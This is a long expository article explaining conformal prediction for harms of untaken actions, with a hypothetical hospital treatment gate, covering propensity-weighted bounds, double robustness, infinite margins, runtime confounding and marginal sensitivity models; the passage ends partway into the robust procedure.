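# Conformal prediction of harm from actions never taken

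## The problem of predicting harm from an action that was not taken

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an error margin around a predictive model's output and guarantees how often the true outcome will fall inside it. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. It works with any kind of model, even a bad one. Statisticians have since extended it to counterfactual outcomes, such as what a drug would have done to a patient who never received it. This extension is useful whenever someone has to judge an action before taking it.

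Consider a hospital whose software proposes treatments. For each patient and each treatment, the software predicts a harm severity score from 0 (no harm) to 100 (the worst). Treatment A is standard, doctors have given treatment B to some patients, and nobody has ever received treatment C. Before a patient receives a proposed treatment, a check called an action gate allows or blocks it according to its predicted harm. Suppose the gate blocks any treatment whose severity could plausibly exceed 50. Applying this rule requires an estimate of how wrong the prediction might be, but if the patient has not had the treatment, there is no outcome to compare the prediction with.

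Statisticians describe the situation with potential outcomes. Each patient has a severity Y(A) under treatment A, a severity Y(B) under B and a severity Y(C) under C, whether or not anyone gives the treatment. Treating the patient reveals one of these numbers and hides the others for good, which is why Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, treat the estimation of causal effects as a problem of missing data. An invented extract from the hospital's records shows the pattern:

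| Patient | Treatment given | Y(A) | Y(B) | Y(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 22 | ? | ? |
| 2 | A | 35 | ? | ? |
| 3 | B | ? | 18 | ? |
| 4 | none yet | ? | ? | ? |

Unlike a lost blood test, which can sometimes be found, the outcome of an action not taken can never be recovered. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, give the real example of mobile stroke units, which are ambulances equipped to diagnose and treat a stroke at the scene. Every stroke patient has one potential outcome with a mobile unit and another with an ordinary ambulance, but the records contain only one of them. The notation also relies on the assumption that one patient's treatment does not change another patient's outcome. Rosenbaum and Rubin note that this assumption can fail when patients compete for resources, as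 they would if patients on treatment B filled the intensive-care beds that patients on A might need.

The outcome the gate has to predict depends on which action is taken, whereas an ordinary forecast concerns a single outcome that the forecaster's choice does not affect. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) therefore uses a separate range of likely outcomes for each action.

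### What "never taken" can mean

The phrase covers three situations, and the answer differs for each.

Patient 1 received treatment A, so their outcome under treatment B, Y(B), is missing. But many similar patients received B, and their Y(B) values are known. The method can use these values to give a bound with a stated error rate, provided that the records include the factors that determined who got which treatment. It reweights the B patients by how likely they were to receive B.

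Treatment B may also be common in the hospital but rare among patients like this one. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* simulates this pattern, with patients in poor health hardly ever receiving one treatment option although nothing forbids it. A bound still exists, but it is wider because it depends on only a few records. Churilov and colleagues distinguish gaps that arise by chance from gaps that a rule creates. If a registry happens to contain no patient aged 70 to 73 who had a thrombectomy (the mechanical removal of a clot), but has several on either side of that age range, cautious interpolation can fill the gap. But if guidelines rule out clot-dissolving drugs more than 24 hours after a stroke, even a very large registry will usually contain no late patients who had the drug. A treatment can therefore have thousands of records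 and still have none that are relevant to the patient at hand.

No patient has a recorded outcome under treatment C, so C is a never-observed action, whereas B is merely untaken for patient 1. More records of A and B add no data to the column for C, and without further assumptions no method can give an informative bound for C.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the version most used in practice, trains the model once and then measures its errors on records not used in training. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the procedure, which works as follows for treatment A.

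1. Using one part of the records, fit any model f that predicts severity from a patient's recorded features x.
2. Take the other part, the calibration set, where the hospital also knows each true severity y. For each record compute a nonconformity score, a number measuring how badly the prediction missed. A common choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the error rate that the hospital will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
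4. For a new patient, report the range from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 17 and the model predicts a severity of 30 for the new patient, the range runs from 13 to 47.

This range should contain the true severity 90% of the time, and *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof by counting. The proof ranks the new patient's score, still unknown, together with the 99 others. If the order of the patients carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The true severity lies inside the range exactly when the new score is no larger than q, the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores. Such a score has at most 89 of the others below it, so it must take one of the lowest 90 places, and the chance of that is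 90 in 100. Ties can only raise this chance, and without ties the coverage never exceeds 1 − α by more than 1/(n + 1).

The count does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the data, which is why statisticians call the method distribution-free. A poor model makes large errors, which make q large and the range wide. But Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the promised rate no longer holds if the hospital tries two models on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smaller errors, because the scores now tend to understate that model's errors on new patients. The calibration set can also be too small to give an informative range. With eight records and α = 0.1, the formula requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the margin is infinite by convention. The range then covers the hospital's whole severity scale, from 0 to 100, and the bound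 is valid but vacuous.

A gate only needs an upper bound on harm, since a patient who fares better than predicted is no reason to block a treatment. The hospital can therefore replace the absolute error with the signed error y − f(x), which is positive when the harm was worse than predicted. The rank and the proof stay the same, and the upper bound on severity is f(x) + q. If q, the 90th smallest signed error, is 14, a patient with a predicted severity of 30 has an upper bound of 44, and a gate with its limit at 50 allows the treatment. A signed error never exceeds the corresponding absolute error, so this bound is never above the top of the two-sided range.

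### Exchangeability and the two kinds of coverage

The count assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them, new case included, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is a weaker assumption than independence. For example, if one assessor, who may be a harsh marker, rated the severity of all 100 patients, the ratings depend on one another but are still exchangeable. If a harsher assessor takes over just before the new patient arrives, the ratings are no longer exchangeable, and the new score will tend towards the top of the ranking.

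Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation*, warn that coverage can become arbitrarily poor when exchangeability fails. They also identify this failure as the central difficulty with untaken actions. The patients who received B may differ systematically from patients in general. If they do, their scores are not exchangeable with the score that patient 1 would have had under B, and the plain procedure loses its guarantee even if every calculation is correct.

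Even where the guarantee holds, it is only for marginal coverage, meaning 90% averaged over all cases. It does not ensure conditional coverage, which would be 90% for each kind of patient. Suppose four fifths of the hospital's patients are under 75, and the upper bound holds for 95% of them but only 70% of older patients. Average coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but the bound is too low for three in ten older patients.

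For coarse groups, a simple remedy is to compute a separate margin from each group's records. A group with no records gets an infinite margin. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the features vary continuously, as a finely measured blood pressure does, any method that guarantees 90% conditional coverage for every possible distribution must include each possible severity, however implausible, at least 90% of the time. Useful conditional coverage therefore requires either grouping the cases or making assumptions about the distribution.

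The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 independent records and no ties, long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%, so a hospital with an unlucky set could stay at 85% indefinitely. With 999 records, the standard deviation falls to about one point. Memmesheimer and colleagues report that about 1,000 records are often enough in practice.

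### How doctors choose between treatments

To learn about B for someone who did not get it, the hospital has to know something about why other people did.

Ignorability is the condition that, among patients with the same recorded covariates (features noted before treatment), the action a patient received is independent of the potential outcomes. If doctors choose between A and B by age and kidney function, and both are in the record, then the choice among 70-year-olds with healthy kidneys is as good as random. But if a doctor gives A to patients who look frail and doesn't record their frailty, the patients on B are hardier than their records suggest, and B looks safer than it is. A properly run randomised trial ensures ignorability by design. Rosenbaum and Rubin caution that outside such trials, researchers usually do not know whether it holds.

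The propensity score, written e(x), is the probability that a patient with covariates x receives the treatment. If about 30% of those 70-year-olds receive B, their propensity score for B is about 0.3. Overlap, also called positivity, requires that every kind of patient had a positive chance of receiving each treatment, so in a comparison of A with B, e(x) must be strictly between 0 and 1. If doctors never give B to patients on dialysis, e(x) is 0 for them and overlap fails.

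Lei and Candès (2020) show in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* that where the propensity score e(x) is 0, their method returns the entire number line as its conformal range. The coverage guarantee still holds because the range contains every possible outcome, but for the same reason the range is uninformative. The propensity score for treatment C is 0 for every patient in the hospital, so the method would return this range for all of them.

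The more a hospital records about its patients, the easier ignorability is to believe, because doctors have less unrecorded information to act on. But more detail also makes overlap harder to satisfy, because fewer patients are alike. Churilov and colleagues point out that adding a covariate may leave some combinations of covariates with no patients on one of the treatments. They advise against using an automatic procedure to select covariates. Choosing them requires a causal account of how doctors decide on treatment, and that account may be wrong.

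### The model's own confidence

The hospital can't simply rely on the model's own confidence instead, because the number alone doesn't show whether it is accurate. Many models attach a probability or a range to each prediction, and a language model will state its confidence when asked. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual correctness. Where researchers had checked, models were often overconfident in wrong outputs.

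*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 500 medical examination questions and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. Only GPT-5, the newest, had comparatively good calibration. It answered 82 to 84% correctly and stated slightly less confidence than that record warranted. Adding warnings that clinical details might be missing hardly changed accuracy. This result is weak evidence of overconfidence, since the warnings left the clinical content unchanged and a model could reasonably ignore them. A second test, which replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", gives stronger evidence. Some models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence, although noticing that the right option is missing is not quite the same skill as noticing that facts about a patient are missing.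 Newer models may well do better, but the hospital would need data on outcomes to find out.

Models designed to express uncertainty can also miss their stated coverage. Lei and Candès tested Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that combines many small decision trees and derives its own probability ranges, on simulated data where they knew the truth. Its 95% ranges for individual treatment effects (the difference between one person's outcomes under two actions) had the intended coverage when the random variation was the same for everyone. When the variation differed from person to person, coverage fell below 95%, especially if the covariates were correlated. Adding a conformal step around the same model brought coverage close to 95% in every setting, and the conformal ranges were almost as narrow as the model's own in the settings where those already had the right coverage.

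Such a step is a frequentist wrapper, a calibration procedure placed around a model that guarantees an error rate whatever the model's quality. The guarantee is frequentist because it concerns long-run frequencies, whereas a model's stated confidence is closer to a degree of belief. The wrapper needs only the model's predictions and the outcomes that followed, not access to its inner workings. Those outcomes have to come from the action in question. The hospital has them for treatment A, and for treatment B from the patients its doctors picked to receive it. It has none for treatment C, so a wrapper around the prediction for C would have no scores to rank.

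## Bounds for an action that other people have received

The hospital has scores to rank for treatment B, but they come from patients whom doctors chose for it, and the margin has to hold for people the doctors might not have chosen. Weighted conformal inference corrects for this by counting some patients' errors more heavily than others'. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the weighting, and Lei and Candès applied it to potential outcomes.

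### How patients on B differ from everyone else

Suppose half the hospital's patients have healthy kidneys and half have impaired kidneys. Doctors choose between A and B based only on kidney function, which is in the record. They give B to 80% of patients with healthy kidneys and to 20% of the others. Of the patients on B, 80% have healthy kidneys, compared with 50% of all patients.

Under ignorability, the mix of covariates is the only difference between the two groups. Among patients with impaired kidneys, the choice of treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, so the 20% who received B have the same distribution of Y(B) as the 80% who did not. In symbols, the records of patients on B follow P(x | B) × P(Y(B) | x), while the bound has to hold for P(x) × P(Y(B) | x). The second factor is the same in both. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. (If doctors also acted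 on something unrecorded, the second factors would differ too, and the weights below would not correct for it.)

Ignoring the shift can make a margin too small. Suppose a margin of 15 points covers 95% of patients with healthy kidneys but only 70% of those with impaired kidneys. Among patients on B it covers 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the ordinary procedure would accept it. Across the whole hospital it covers only 82.5%. Tibshirani and colleagues found a drop of about this size in data on noise from aircraft wing sections. When they deliberately shifted the covariates of the test cases, ordinary 90% ranges covered 82.2% of outcomes on average over 5,000 trials. Weighting with the true weights raised this to 90.8%.

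The right weight for a patient with covariates x is the frequency of such patients in the target population divided by their frequency among patients on B, or w(x) = P(x) / P(x | B). By Bayes' rule, P(x | B) = e(x)P(x) / P(B), where e(x) is the propensity score for B. P(x) therefore cancels, leaving w(x) = P(B) / e(x). Since P(B) is the same for every patient and only the relative sizes of the weights matter, the hospital can use 1/e(x).

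A patient with healthy kidneys therefore gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and one with impaired kidneys gets 1/0.2 = 5. The weight of 5 means that the hospital has five patients with impaired kidneys for every one who received B. In a typical calibration set of 100 patients on B, ten have errors above 15 points, four with healthy kidneys and six with impaired kidneys. These ten make up 10% of the set, but after weighting they carry 4 × 1.25 + 6 × 5 = 35 out of a total weight of 200, or 17.5%, which is the margin's true failure rate across the hospital.

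### The procedure step by step

Lei and Candès combine the weights with quantile regression, which predicts the level that an outcome will stay below with a chosen probability. For a 90% range, the usual choice is the 5% and 95% quantiles. These quantiles can be further apart for patients whose outcomes are harder to predict, whereas a fixed margin around a prediction is equally wide for every patient.

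1. Split the records of patients on B into a training part and a calibration part. On the training part, fit any model of the lower quantile q_lo(x) and the upper quantile q_hi(x) of severity. Estimate e(x) from training records of both treatments, unless the design of a trial has fixed it.
2. For each calibration patient i, compute the score V_i = max{q_lo(x_i) − y_i, y_i − q_hi(x_i)}. This is the distance by which the true severity fell outside the predicted range. It is negative if the severity fell inside.
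3. Give each calibration patient the weight W_i = 1/e(x_i) and the new patient the weight w = 1/e(x).
4. Divide every weight by the total, ΣW_i + w, so that the shares add up to 1. Place each calibration patient's share at that patient's score, and place the new patient's share at infinity.
5. Starting from the smallest score, add up the shares until they reach 1 − α. The score at which this happens is the margin η(x).
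6. Report the range from q_lo(x) − η(x) to q_hi(x) + η(x).

The method puts the new patient's share of the weight at infinity because the patient belongs in the ranking but has no known score, so it assumes the worst possible one. Ordinary split conformal prediction does the same less visibly, with an equal share for everyone. Unequal weights make the margin depend on the patient. In the kidney example, a new patient with impaired kidneys raises the total weight from 200 to 205. At most a tenth of that, 20.5, may lie above the margin, and the new patient's own 5 already does. The remaining 15.5 is enough for the errors of three other patients with impaired kidneys. The margin therefore has to rise from 15 points, because the errors above 15 points have a total weight of 35.

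If the gate needs only an upper bound, the hospital can fit q_hi alone at the 90% level, use y − q_hi(x) as the score, and report q_hi(x) + η(x) as the bound.

The weight 1/e(x) is right when the bound should hold on average over all the hospital's patients. Lei and Candès give weights for other targets as well:

| Patients over whom coverage is averaged | Weight on patients who received B, for bounding Y(B) | Weight on patients who received A, for bounding Y(A) |
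|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1/e(x) | 1/(1 − e(x)) |
| Patients who received B | 1 | e(x)/(1 − e(x)) |
| Patients who received A | (1 − e(x))/e(x) | 1 |
| Patients of another hospital | r(x)/e(x) | r(x)/(1 − e(x)) |

Here r(x) is the frequency of patients like x in the other hospital divided by their frequency in this one. Patient 4, who is still waiting for a treatment, belongs to the first row. Patient 1 has already received A, so a bound on what B would have done to patients who received A uses the third row. This shift is more severe, because the weights are 0.25 for healthy kidneys and 4 for impaired ones, a ratio of 16 to 1 instead of the first row's 4 to 1. *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) extends the approach to hospitals with more than two treatments, again treating the difference between treatment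 groups as covariate shift.

### Exact weights and the finite-sample guarantee

If the hospital knows e(x) exactly, coverage is at least 1 − α with any number of records, any distribution of outcomes and any quantile model, however poor. The proof adapts the counting argument for ordinary conformal prediction, which considers the records of the calibration patients and the new patient together, without identifying which is new. In ordinary conformal prediction each record is equally likely to be the new one, but here the probabilities differ. Suppose there are two records, one from a calibration patient drawn from those on B and one from a new patient drawn from the whole hospital, and that one patient has healthy kidneys and the other impaired kidneys. The chance of drawing healthy kidneys from the B group and impaired kidneys from the hospital is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of the reverse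 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The patient with impaired kidneys is therefore four times as likely to be the new one, which matches the ratio of the weights, 5 to 1.25.

The new patient's score therefore behaves like a random draw from all the scores, with probabilities equal to the shares. A draw from any distribution has a probability of at least 1 − α of falling at or below that distribution's 1 − α quantile. This guarantee still holds after the new patient's share is moved to infinity, because the move leaves the quantile unchanged if the new score was above it and cannot lower the quantile otherwise.

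A randomised trial meets the condition because the investigators set e(x) themselves. If everyone has the same chance of receiving B, the weights are equal and the ordinary procedure is enough. If the chance differs between groups, for example 70% for patients under 75 and 30% for older ones, the weights are 1/0.7 and 1/0.3. Patients must also take the treatment they are assigned, and the guarantee is only for patients like those in the trial. To apply the bound to its own patients, a hospital would need the last row of the table, and it would usually have to estimate r(x), which makes the guarantee approximate.

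Weighting also reduces the information in the records. Under a common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues quote, the effective sample size is (ΣW_i)² / ΣW_i². For the 100 patients in the kidney example, this is 200² / (80 × 1.25² + 20 × 5²) = 64. In the wing-section data, coverage with the correct weights was right on average, but it varied more from trial to trial than the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction did without a shift.

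### Estimated weights and double robustness

Outside a trial, the hospital has to estimate e(x), and errors in the estimate can lower coverage. Lei and Candès prove that coverage is still at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is half the average absolute difference between the true and estimated weights, with each set scaled to average 1 among patients on B.

Suppose the hospital estimates the two propensities in the kidney example as 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. With the estimated weights of 1.33 and 4, the patients on B resemble a population in which 57% have healthy kidneys, when the true figure is 50%. Here Δ is about 0.07, so guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 83%. This is a worst case. If the margin covered one group 25 percentage points more often than the other, coverage would fall by less than two points. The hospital cannot compute Δ without the true propensities. Fitting the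 propensity model on separate records does not restore the exact guarantee. Souto and Diamantis (2026) point this out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects*, which extends these methods to outcomes that have a shape, such as a pattern of lesions.

Lei and Candès also prove that coverage approaches at least 1 − α as the training and calibration sets grow, if either the propensity model or the quantile model becomes accurate. This property, called double robustness, means the hospital does not have to know which model is accurate.

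If the propensities are right, the weights are right, and the argument for known propensities applies whatever the quality of the quantile model. Now suppose only the quantile model is right. With levels at 5% and 95%, the true severity falls inside the predicted range for 90% of patients with healthy kidneys and 90% of patients with impaired kidneys, so 90% of the scores in each group are at or below zero. Reweighting the groups does not change a percentage that is the same in both, so even with bad weights the margin is close to zero and the reported range is close to the correct one. Coverage then also approaches 90% for nearly every kind of patient, which accurate propensities alone would not ensure.

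The quantile model and the propensity model can both fail for the same patients. Patients who rarely receive B supply few outcomes, so the quantile model is likely to be least accurate for them. Their weights are also the most sensitive to error, since estimating a propensity of 0.01 as 0.02 halves the weight from 100 to 50. If both models are wrong about these patients, the theorem gives no assurance. It also gives none if ignorability fails, because both halves of the argument assume it.

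### The simulation

Lei and Candès tested their method and the Bayesian additive regression trees in the same simulation. Each data set had 1,000 records with either 10 or 100 covariates, only two of which affected the average outcome. They also varied whether the covariates were correlated and whether the amount of random variation was the same for everyone, which gave eight settings in all. In each setting they generated 100 data sets and checked 95% ranges against 10,000 new cases per data set. They fixed the untreated outcome at zero, so a range for the treatment effect was also a range for the treated outcome.

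They also tested causal forest and the X-learner, two machine-learning methods that estimate the average effect for people with given covariates and put a confidence range around it.

The weighted conformal method came close to 95% coverage with all three quantile models tested, not only with the Bayesian trees. Causal forest and the X-learner covered individual outcomes far too rarely, because a range around an average does not allow for variation between individuals. More data makes the mismatch worse by narrowing the range. Souto and Diamantis prove that as such a range shrinks, the share of individuals inside it falls to zero, unless some individuals have exactly the average effect. More seriously, both methods also missed the averages they were designed to cover, in every setting, and did worse with 100 covariates than with 10.

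For the settings with 10 covariates and uneven variation, Lei and Candès then sorted the new cases into ten groups by how variable their outcomes were. The three other methods' coverage fell as the outcomes became more variable. The conformal method's coverage stayed steady with quantile forests or gradient boosting. It did less well with the Bayesian trees, though still better than the trees alone. A conformal step can correct a poor model's average coverage without making the model equally reliable for everyone.

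The conditions were favourable because ignorability held by construction and propensities ranged from 0.25 to 0.5, so no case had a weight above 4. The results are good evidence that the calibration works with a few hundred treated patients and estimated propensities, but they do not show whether it works for patients who hardly ever receive the treatment.

### When the bound becomes vacuous

The margin can be infinite for such patients. The shares of the known scores add up to 1 minus the new patient's share. If the new patient's share is larger than α, that total is less than 1 − α, so step 5 reaches infinity before it reaches its target. Souto and Diamantis state that the margin is finite if and only if the new patient's share, w / (ΣW_i + w), is at most α.

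Suppose the hospital has 200 calibration patients on B whose weights add up to 800, and α is 0.1. The table shows four new patients. The fourth column is the most weight that known scores above the margin can have. It equals a tenth of the total, minus the new patient's own weight.

| Chance of receiving B, e(x) | Weight, 1/e(x) | Share of the total | Known weight allowed above the margin | Margin |
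|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.5% | 76.4 | finite |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.4% | 62 | finite |
| 0.012 | 83.3 | 9.4% | 5 | finite |
| 0.01 | 100 | 11.1% | none | infinite |

Solving w / (800 + w) = 0.1 gives w = 88.9, so the limit is a propensity of about 0.011. The margin becomes less reliable before the propensity falls that low. At a propensity of 0.012, the known scores above the margin can have a total weight of only 5. The average calibration patient has a weight of 4, so the margin is roughly the second-largest score in the set and depends on one or two unusual patients.

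A stricter error rate raises the minimum propensity a patient needs for a finite margin. With α = 0.01, the largest admissible weight is 8.1, so any patient with less than about a 12% chance of receiving B gets an infinite margin. More records lower that minimum. With 2,000 calibration patients and weights adding up to 8,000, a 90% bound stays finite down to a propensity of about 0.001. If the propensity is exactly zero, as with treatment C, no number of records makes the bound finite.

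An infinite bound satisfies the coverage guarantee but gives the gate no information about harm. On the hospital's scale, it becomes an upper bound of 100, so a gate with a limit of 50 blocks treatment B. The gate would also block B if it were known to be dangerous for the patient. Anyone reading the gate's decisions should be able to tell these cases apart, because a known danger calls for a different treatment, while an infinite bound calls for more data.

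Infinite bounds can also raise average coverage above the coverage of the finite bounds. An infinite bound never fails, so if a fifth of patients get one, overall coverage can be 90% even when the finite bounds hold for only 87.5% of the other patients. The patients with finite bounds are the ones for whom the gate might allow the treatment. Souto and Diamantis therefore treat coverage, the frequency of unbounded ranges and the width of the finite ones as separate measures of performance.

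The hospital can avoid very large weights by changing the population that the guarantee refers to. With overlap weights, it weights each patient on B by 1 − e(x) instead of 1/e(x). No weight can then exceed 1, and for α = 0.1 the margin is finite for everyone once the calibration weights add up to at least 9. But the 90% coverage is now an average over a population in which each kind of patient counts in proportion to e(x)(1 − e(x)). A patient with a propensity of 0.01 counts about a twenty-fifth as much as one with a propensity of 0.5. The patient who had an infinite bound now has a finite one, mainly because errors on such patients hardly affect the average.

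### When software influences who gets treated

In the running example, software proposes the treatments, so its choices affect which outcomes the hospital later records. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this feedback in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*. A standard method for sequential data widens the next range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, which keeps long-run coverage near 90% for the treatments that patients actually receive. The overall record of coverage can therefore look perfect, but the method does not control how often the range for B would have held across all patients, including those who received A. In one simulation, where an action's probability could be as low as 0.1%, nominal 90% ranges covered only about 42% of that action's outcomes across all cases.

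The correction uses the propensity again. When a patient with a 5% chance of receiving B does receive it and the range misses, the miss counts 20 times. Patients who do not receive B count as zero. Since 5% of 20 is 1, the average is an unbiased estimate of the miss rate across everyone. If the software chooses partly at random and records its probabilities, the hospital knows the propensities exactly, which is an advantage over records of doctors' decisions. But the software must give every treatment some minimum probability for every patient, and the error shrinks only as the number of decisions times that minimum grows. With a minimum of 1%, 20,000 decisions give an effective sample size of 200. The 90% guarantee applies to the average over a long run of decisions, not to the next patient.

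A gate can easily break the minimum-probability condition. If it blocks B for every patient with an infinite bound, no such patient receives B, so their bounds stay infinite however long the hospital collects data.

Repeated decisions about the same person complicate the problem further, because that person's outcomes depend on one another. *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework* (Bose and Dempsey, 2025) addresses this dependence in trials that randomise phone-based health interventions many times per participant. Its lower limit on coverage falls as the data depart further from exchangeability.

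### Confounders that are missing at the time of the decision

All of this requires the new patient's covariates, including every recorded confounder (a factor that influenced both treatment and outcome). Some confounders may be in past records but unavailable when a decision is due. For example, past patients' files may contain a kidney test whose result takes a day, while the gate's decision is due within the hour. This problem is called runtime confounding, and Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026) address it in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*.

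Leaving the kidney test out of the analysis would break ignorability, because doctors used it to choose between A and B. But if the analysis includes the test, the weight 1/e(x) for the new patient depends on a result that nobody has yet.

Barnatchez and colleagues avoid this problem by using the test only for past patients. The prediction and the score use only v, the covariates that are quickly available, so the hospital can apply them to anyone. To predict severity under B, the hospital fits a model on the full records, which contain all the covariates x, and then averages that model's predictions over past patients with similar v. Each past patient who received B gets a weight that is the product of two factors. The first, 1/e(x), is calculated from the full record and corrects for how doctors chose treatments. The second, (1 − κ(v)) / κ(v), corrects for any change in the kind of patient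 who comes in, where κ(v) is the probability that a person with covariates v belongs to the past data rather than the new population. The hospital then looks for a single margin that the weighted scores stay below 90% of the time.

Their preferred version adds two models that estimate how likely the score is to stay below the margin, the first given x and the second given v alone. The resulting coverage error has two parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The other depends on the error of the first score model times the error in the propensity, plus the error of the second times the error in κ. If each of the four models has an error of around 0.1, each product is around 0.01. This is a stronger form of double robustness, because a product can be small even when both of its models are mediocre. But the guarantee holds only in large samples. According to the paper,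 exact finite-sample guarantees are generally impossible to obtain when the covariate shift has to be estimated.

In simulations with 5, 10 or 15 confounders missing at decision time, a method that ignored them missed its 90% target at every sample size, and by more as the number of missing confounders grew. Whether its ranges were too wide or too narrow depended on the type of score, so a hospital could not assume that they were wide enough to be safe. Both the weighted method and a more elaborate version of it came close to 90%, and the elaborate version tended to give ranges that were as narrow or narrower. On data modelled on a large school experiment, however, the elaborate version was slightly off target, while the simpler weighting performed well. These results therefore support correcting for missing confounders more strongly than they support using the elaborate version to do so.

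The approach needs two assumptions that the hospital cannot test. The past records must contain every confounder, and the quickly available covariates must account for any difference in Y(B) between past and new patients. The second assumption would fail if new patients had worse kidneys than past patients with the same v, as might happen after a nearby dialysis centre closed.

The method also lacks one of the original's safeguards. It gives all new patients the same margin and puts no weight at infinity, so a patient with almost no counterparts among those who received B will ordinarily still get a finite range. The 90% is an average over new patients whose kidney results are unknown, and coverage may be much lower among those whose kidneys turn out to be impaired. If the decision can wait a day for the test, the gate can use the full record instead.

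## Allowing for causes of treatment that were not recorded

Every bound on treatment B so far depends on ignorability. If doctors withhold B from patients who look frail and do not record their frailty, the bound comes out too low, and the gate may allow a treatment that does serious harm. If instead doctors regard B as the stronger drug and give it more often to patients who look sick, patients on B do worse than other patients with the same records would have done on B. The bound then comes out too high, and the gate blocks a treatment it could have allowed.

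The records cannot show which of these happened, or whether either did. Suppose a quarter of a group of patients with identical records received B, and 10% of those who received it had a severity above 50. Under ignorability, 10% of the others would also have exceeded 50 on B. If doctors withheld B from the frail, the figure for the others might be 30%. The records would look the same in both cases, however many were collected, because they contain no value of Y(B) for anyone who received A.

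Ronald Fisher argued in 1958 that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. A year later, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that such a trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole association, which was hard to believe (recounted in Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022, *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*). In this approach, called sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a limit on the strength of the hidden factor and works out which conclusions still hold.

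### The marginal sensitivity model

Conformal methods mostly use a limit that Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, the marginal sensitivity model. Let u stand for whatever influenced the doctors but is missing from the record, and let e(x, u) be the chance of receiving B given both x and u. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The model assumes that, for every x and u,

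1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

Knowing the hidden factor can therefore multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ. When Γ = 1, the hidden factor has no influence on treatment, which is the ignorability assumption. Larger values allow more confounding.

Suppose e(x) is 0.25, so the odds of receiving B are 1 to 3. With Γ = 2, the true odds for any one patient lie between 1 to 6 and 2 to 3, so the chance of receiving B is between 1/7 and 2/5. Of every twelve such patients, seven might look frail and have a 1/7 chance, while the other five look robust and have a 2/5 chance. The average is still 0.25, so the hospital could not detect this difference from its records.

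Under Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 model, the odds of treatment for two patients with the same record but different values of u can differ by at most a factor of Γ. In the example, the robust patients' odds are four times the frail patients' odds, which the marginal model allows at Γ = 2 but Rosenbaum's allows only if Γ is at least 4. Rosenbaum's condition is stricter at the same Γ, so a bound that is valid under the marginal model is also valid under his.

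Neither model restricts what u is. Jin, Ren and Candès (2023), who brought the marginal model into conformal inference in *Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects*, point out that u could even be the potential outcomes themselves. A suitable u therefore always exists, and the only substantial assumption is the limit Γ.

### From Γ to a range of weights

Weighted conformal inference corrects for the doctors' choices by giving each patient on B the weight 1/e(x). With hidden confounding, the correct weight also depends on the outcome. If s is the probability of receiving B among patients with record x and outcome Y(B) = y, then by Bayes' rule these patients are P(B)/s times as frequent in the whole hospital as among patients on B. The constant P(B) again drops out, so the weight is 1/s.

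The hospital cannot estimate s, because it would need to know Y(B) for patients who received A. But s is an average of e(x, u) over the patients with that record and outcome, and an average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers it averages. The odds of s are therefore also within a factor Γ of the odds of e(x). Since 1/s equals 1 + (1 − s)/s, the weight satisfies

1 + (1/Γ) × (1 − e(x))/e(x) ≤ 1/s ≤ 1 + Γ × (1 − e(x))/e(x).

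At Γ = 1, both ends of the weight's range equal 1/e(x). If e(x) = 0.25, the weight is exactly 4 at Γ = 1 and lies between 2.5 and 7 at Γ = 2.

By the same argument, no level of harm under B can be more than Γ times as common in patients who received A as in patients with the same record who received B. In the group where 10% of patients on B passed a severity of 50, Γ = 2 means that at most 20% of the patients on A would have passed it under B, which rules out the 30%.

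The range also depends on which patients the bound is for. Patient 1 received A, and a bound for patients who received A uses weights between (1/Γ)(1 − e(x))/e(x) and Γ(1 − e(x))/e(x), which here are 1.5 and 6. The upper limit is four times the lower one, compared with 2.8 times for patients in general. The ratio is smaller for patients in general because a quarter of them received B, and the hospital knows their outcomes.

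### The robust procedure

Jin and colleagues keep the model and scores from weighted conformal inference and look for the least favourable weights within the range.

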